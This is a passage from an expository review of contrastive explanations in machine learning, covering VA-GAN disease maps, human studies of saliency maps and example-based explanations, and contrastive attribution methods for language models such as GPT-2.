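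In this example, the classifier makes no mistake. The faint pattern is real evidence, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. The altered image is realistic, so an accurate model of typical images would not rule it out. A generator would rule it out only if it failed to reproduce the pattern. Adversarial training that allowed changes of 0.03 or more would make these pixels useless, because the adversary could remove the difference between the classes.

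The example does not prove that adversarial changes in photographs usually exploit such patterns. Some may exploit features the classifier learned by accident in training, which carry no information about real images. Both kinds of feature are deciding features, because changing them shifts the classifier's output toward another class. An engineer testing a system's security needs to know about both, but someone learning to distinguish two species may not need either.

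### Every visible effect of a disease

Doctors may need to see more than the smallest change that would alter a classifier's decision. In *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) wanted to show every visible effect of a disease in a patient's scan. They argued that a classifier may ignore weaker features if a stronger one already provides the same information. If a patient has several lesions and one is enough for the diagnosis, a map of the classifier may leave out the others.

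Their method, VA-GAN, uses no classifier. A network M produces a map that, when added to a patient's image, should make it indistinguishable from images in a baseline group. A second network D, the critic, tries to tell the altered images from real baseline images. Training solves

min_M max_D E_baseline[D(x)] − E_disease[D(x + M(x))] + λ‖M(x)‖₁

where E is the average over a group and the last term keeps the map small. The formula also limits how steeply D can vary.

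In the invented example, a contrastive explanation needs to change only the husky's muzzle to make the classifier choose "tabby". A map that makes huskies as a group indistinguishable from tabbies must also change the eyes of most blue-eyed huskies, because 40% of huskies have blue eyes, compared with 5% of tabbies. It can leave the fur unchanged, since fur is equally common in both groups.

Baumgartner and colleagues first tested VA-GAN on 10,000 artificial images. Each "patient" image had a square in the centre and another in the upper left or lower right, while "healthy" images contained only noise. They then used 5,778 brain scans to study the difference between mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. For 50 people who had progressed from the first to the second, they compared the maps with the changes between earlier and later scans. The table gives the maps' average correlation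 with the known or observed effects.

| Method | Artificial images | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| VA-GAN | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Class activation mapping | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Smallest smooth change to the classifier's output | 0.06 | 0.11 |

On the artificial images, the gradient-based maps mostly marked the central square, which every patient image contained. They may have described the classifier correctly, since the square was enough to identify the class. The maps' low scores show that they missed effects in the images, but don't show that they misdescribed the classifier.

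Abductive explanations could reveal some of this redundancy. If a classifier predicted disease from either square alone, each square would form a separate abductive explanation, and the contrastive explanation would contain both. If it used only the centre, the other square would appear in neither type of explanation, and only a method that analyses the images themselves could find it.

On the brain scans, the gradient-based maps were noisy and tended to mark only the hippocampus, the most predictive region for Alzheimer's disease. VA-GAN also marked changes around the fluid-filled ventricles and, in a patient at a later stage, in the temporal lobe. Baumgartner and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from the correlations, because the differences between scans also include noise and the effects of ageing. VA-GAN also captures ageing, so its maps can show the effects of age as disease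 if the patients are older than the baseline group.

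## Comparisons with human judgement

A map can separate two classes correctly without being useful to the person looking at it. Researchers have therefore asked people to name the class a map explains, spot wrong predictions, learn the classes, or guess what a model will do. Some of these studies compare ordinary explanations with contrastive ones.

### Naming the class from its map

Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs with exactly two labelled object classes and made a map for each class. They showed the maps to 43 online workers, who had to choose which of the two classes each map depicted. They collected nine answers for each of 90 combinations of image and class. Workers chose correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation.

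If a method produces the same map for both classes, people can only guess, and will be right about half the time. The result for guided backpropagation is therefore roughly what maps that barely depend on the class would give. Guided Grad-CAM did better, but 61% is still low for telling apart two objects in the same picture.

In a second test, 54 workers saw maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. Positive scores favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could recognise the better network even from guided backpropagation maps, which hardly vary with the class, perhaps because the better network's maps looked cleaner.

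### Spotting wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four classes and chose which one they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

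The studies covered Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training images that the model has learned to treat as representative. The table gives the percentage results for bird species. Guessing would give 25% in the last two columns.

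| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class picked, model correct | Right class picked, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not tested |

Participants believed most predictions that came with an explanation, including most of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, they usually identified the right class among four when the network's prediction was correct, but performed close to chance when it was wrong.

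Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM identified its prediction 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave some indication of the network's prediction, but almost none of whether it was correct. An accurate explanation of a wrong decision need not look wrong, so this is not necessarily a fault in the maps.

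BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the largest total, so participants only had to find the strongest of four maps. They did so 50% of the time when the prediction was correct and 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps for the leading classes look too similar. Contrastive maps might make the differences easier to see, but *HIVE* did not include any.

Participants' ratings of how similar an image region was to a prototype also had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's ratings of vague criteria on a fine scale are unreliable, and that *HIVE* hid the activation values that prototype models use. These objections apply less to the Grad-CAM results, where participants mainly had to choose a class.

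### Teaching people to distinguish birds

Contrastive explanations should be especially helpful to someone learning to tell two similar species apart. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student practised on nine images of two bird species and then classified five more without help. After a mistake in practice, the student saw a counterfactual explanation (the regions to swap between two photographs), a Grad-CAM map, or only a message that the answer was wrong.

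Average test accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with neither. The students completed about 160 sessions. If these were evenly divided, the advantage over Grad-CAM was about 12 answers out of 270. Goyal and colleagues report confidence levels of only 87% for the difference from no explanation and 51% for the difference from Grad-CAM, and call for further study. In a smaller test, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactual explanations and 61.7% without.

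Wang and Vasconcelos found a much larger effect with SCOUT, which multiplies three heat maps to find regions that support one class but not the other. They taught students to distinguish the hooded warbler from the Kentucky warbler, using images darkened outside the highlighted regions. Before the lesson, all the students answered "don't know". After seeing ten pairs of birds, students who saw the highlighted regions classified 95% of the test images correctly, compared with 60% for those who saw randomly chosen regions and 77% for those who saw the whole images.

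Directing the students' attention to the right places clearly helped, since they learned more from parts of the photographs than from whole photographs. But the experiment used only one pair of species and did not include an ordinary saliency map, so it doesn't show whether the contrast caused the improvement.

Vandenhende and colleagues repeated the test with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species, whose names they replaced with "class A" and "class B". Accuracy was 77.4% with SCOUT, 76.7% with the method of Goyal and colleagues and 80.5% with their own, which swaps only matching body parts. SCOUT thus did not reach its earlier 95% on this wider range of birds. When they selected image pairs on which their method matched parts much better than the other two, accuracy was 82.1% with their method, 62.8% with SCOUT and 64.3% with the method of Goyal and colleagues. The selection favoured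 their method, but the result suggests that people learn little from explanations that compare different body parts, such as one bird's head and another's legs.

A lesson can also be good without describing the classifier. For example, people can learn the difference between two warblers from a field guide that never mentions a network.

### Typical examples and comparative examples

Explanations can also consist of examples. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, some users saw normative explanations (training drawings of the object they had meant to draw) and others saw comparative explanations (drawings from similar classes).

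Users who saw the normative examples felt that they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. The comparative examples did not always improve users' opinion of it. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised users. If so, the comparative examples may have been more informative. A user who draws an avocado and sees that the network confuses it with a pear has learned something about the network, even if they now think less of it. The study measured what users felt and believed about the system, so its results do not show which kind of example taught them more.

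### Explaining the next word

A language model is a softmax classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. One can therefore ask why it predicted one token rather than another.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually gives the most weight to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". Like fur in the husky example, "from" supports both the target and the foils "crying" and "walking", which have the same ending. The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

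Their methods start from the difference between the model's outputs for the target token t and the foil j:

d(x) = f_t(x) − f_j(x)

Here x_i is the list of numbers that represents the i-th input token. They score each token in one of three ways:

- The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the entries of ∇d with respect to x_i.
- Contrastive gradient times input is the dot product of that gradient with x_i.
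- Contrastive erasure is d(x) − d(x without token i), where "without" means setting x_i to zero.

If the outputs are logits, all three scores are shift-invariant. But the gradient norm has no sign, so it is the same for "barking rather than crying" and "crying rather than barking".

Yin and Neubig first compared the explanations with grammatical evidence. They used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a sentence ungrammatical, and wrote rules to identify the word that determines the correct choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They ranked the input tokens by score and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the first correct token, so a perfect method scores 1. The table gives results for GPT-2 on four types of sentence, with an example of each.

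| Example, with the rejected word | Random | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many teenagers were helping themselves (herself) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't (don't) appear | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Tracy praises those lucky guys (guy) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse (mice) | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

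The contrastive versions did better on the first three types and worse on the last. In "this mouse", the deciding word comes immediately before the target, where ordinary gradient times input usually places the most weight. Yin and Neubig found that the benefit of contrast generally grew with the distance between the evidence and the target. Averaged over all eleven listed types, their GPT-2 results rise from 0.60 to 0.66 with contrast for gradient times input and from 0.60 to 0.65 for erasure, while random scores reach 0.57. The average improvement is modest, but some individual types show large gains or losses. The test also assumes that GPT-2 relies on the same word a grammarian would.

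A vocabulary contains too many foils to examine one at a time, so Yin and Neubig computed explanations for up to 10,000 foils per target and grouped foils with similar explanations. For the target "he", the female pronouns formed a group; for "black", other colours formed one group and nationalities another. A user could then ask about a few groups instead of thousands of words.

### Predicting what a language model will say

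In their user study, Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict GPT-2's output. The students saw the beginning of a sentence, two possible next words and, in most conditions, an explanation of the model's choice. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 answers. GPT-2 had chosen the correct word in half of the sentences.

| Explanation | All answers correct | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
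|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Contrastive explanations improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over ordinary ones, a difference that just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 was wrong, the students' accuracy stayed close to 50% in every condition, so no explanation helped them much to anticipate its mistakes.

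Contrast raised the share of erasure explanations that students rated useful from 46.5% to 64.9%, but it raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 64.6%. As in the QuickDraw study, people's impression of an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring how well they can use it.

### What people mark as evidence

Supporters of contrastive explanations often argue that people naturally explain things contrastively. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) say that people both produce and interpret explanations this way. Elisha and colleagues also describe contrastive explanations as closer to how people explain things.

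In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues tested this with 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. They asked some annotators why a biography described, say, a nurse, and others why it described a nurse rather than a physician. Each annotator marked a rationale, meaning the words that answered the question. Three people marked each biography in each condition, and the researchers kept the words that a majority chose.

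The ordinary rationales averaged eight words, and the contrastive ones averaged four. In a surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil. A medical degree is typical of surgeons, but physicians have one too.

Eberle and colleagues nevertheless stress how similar the two kinds of rationale were. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two conditions ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the occupation, about the same as between annotators within one condition. The researchers conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default.

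Kappa is not very sensitive to the difference that matters here, though. Suppose the ordinary rationale has eight words from a 60-word biography, and the contrastive rationale consists of four of them. Kappa is then 0.63, well within the observed range, even though half the evidence is gone. The results are therefore compatible with people starting from typical evidence and dropping what the foil shares. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the contrastive group to leave out words that supported the foil. Eberle and colleagues also screened that group more strictly, using a trial to exclude people who disagreed too much with the others.

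They then compared the rationales with explanations of three language models, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes. The contrastive explanations used the difference between two logits. For each biography, they selected as many of the model's highest-scoring words as people had marked. Over all occupations, using contrastive instead of ordinary explanations changed agreement with people by at most 0.06.

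One reason is that the two kinds of model explanation were often similar. The table gives the range of rank correlations between them for the three sizes of each model.

| Data | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five medical occupations | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Eight classes of animal | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

For film reviews with only two classes, positive and negative, the correlation was above 0.99. With two classes, one logit tends to fall as the other rises, so subtracting one from the other changes little.

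T5's lower correlations may have a related cause. RoBERTa and GPT-2 each had a new output layer with one logit per class, whereas T5 wrote the label as text. T5's logits therefore covered a whole vocabulary and could contain a large common component, which only the contrastive explanation removes. Eberle and colleagues did not measure this component, and it would not explain why GPT-2 had lower correlations than RoBERTa. However, they suggest that contrast is more useful for models that generate text.

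The two explanations were also more similar when the model was more certain of its label, especially for RoBERTa. Eberle and colleagues caution that dentist and psychologist are very different classes, and that the results might differ with hundreds of closely related classes.

### Recent work on larger models

Newer models can write their own explanations. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested four models that accept both images and text, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4. The models classified a photograph after seeing one or five labelled examples of each class. Accuracy was 93.8% when they gave only the label and 90.1% when they also had to justify it in a formal logical language. Each condition had 416 trials, so the difference is about 15 answers.

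Another language model scored the explanations, partly on whether they named features that distinguish the predicted class from the alternatives. Three researchers also scored 192 of the trials, and their average scores on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the model's. Explanations that named distinguishing features tended to accompany correct predictions. Part of this link is unavoidable, because it is hard to name features that favour a wrong label while describing only what is in the photograph. A written explanation is also a separate output from the label, and it may leave out whatever determined the label.

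Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, contrasted alternative next words in ten language models, without human participants. For a concept such as gender, they paired the actual next word, "she", with an alternative, "he", in the same sentence. They averaged the difference in either the model's activations or the gradients of its loss between the two cases over many sentences. For the usual loss, the difference between the two gradients is minus the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

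Across 15 tasks, differences in activations were best at detecting whether a concept was present, while differences in gradients were best at changing the model's output. This resembles the difference between activation patterns and weights in linear models.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it agrees with what people would mark, and faithful if it reflects what the model uses. Studies often measure plausibility and draw conclusions about faithfulness. In the test of *Grad-CAM++*, 13 people saw pairs of maps for 250 images and were asked which map better described the object. The new method scored 110 and Grad-CAM 56, with the remaining images counted as ties, and the paper interprets this as greater trust in the network. But a hand-drawn outline of the object would probably have scored even higher, although it contains no information about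 the network.

If a network recognises sled dogs by the snow behind them, a map that outlines the dog would please most viewers but hide the problem, while a faithful map of the snow would look like a mistake. Better localisation does not necessarily make a map more convincing or useful. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well Grad-CAM maps located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction.

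Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, which the researchers present as evidence that the method is robust. Yet the network now gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The maps are plausible, in that they match what a person sees in the photograph, but they don't show why the network chose "airliner".

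Disagreement with human rationales can be just as misleading. None of the human rationales in Eberle and colleagues' study contained gendered words, but the models' explanations did, most often for nurses and surgeons. An explanation that marks "she" as evidence for "nurse" scores lower on plausibility, even if the model relies on that word. Eberle and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why GPT-2 agreed less with people than the other models did.

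Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar bias in a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which few people would accept as evidence of a profession. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.
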